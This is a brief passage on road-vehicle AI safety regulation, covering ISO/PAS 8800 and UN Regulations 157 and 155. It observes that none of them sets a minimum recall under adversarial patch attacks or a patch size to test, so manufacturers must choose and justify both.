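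ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including hazards caused by insufficient outputs from a trained model. UN Regulation 157 requires that cyber attacks not impair an automated lane-keeping system, and manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation 155. None of these documents sets a minimum recall under a patch attack or specifies a patch size to test. The manufacturer has to choose both and justify the choice to the approval authority.
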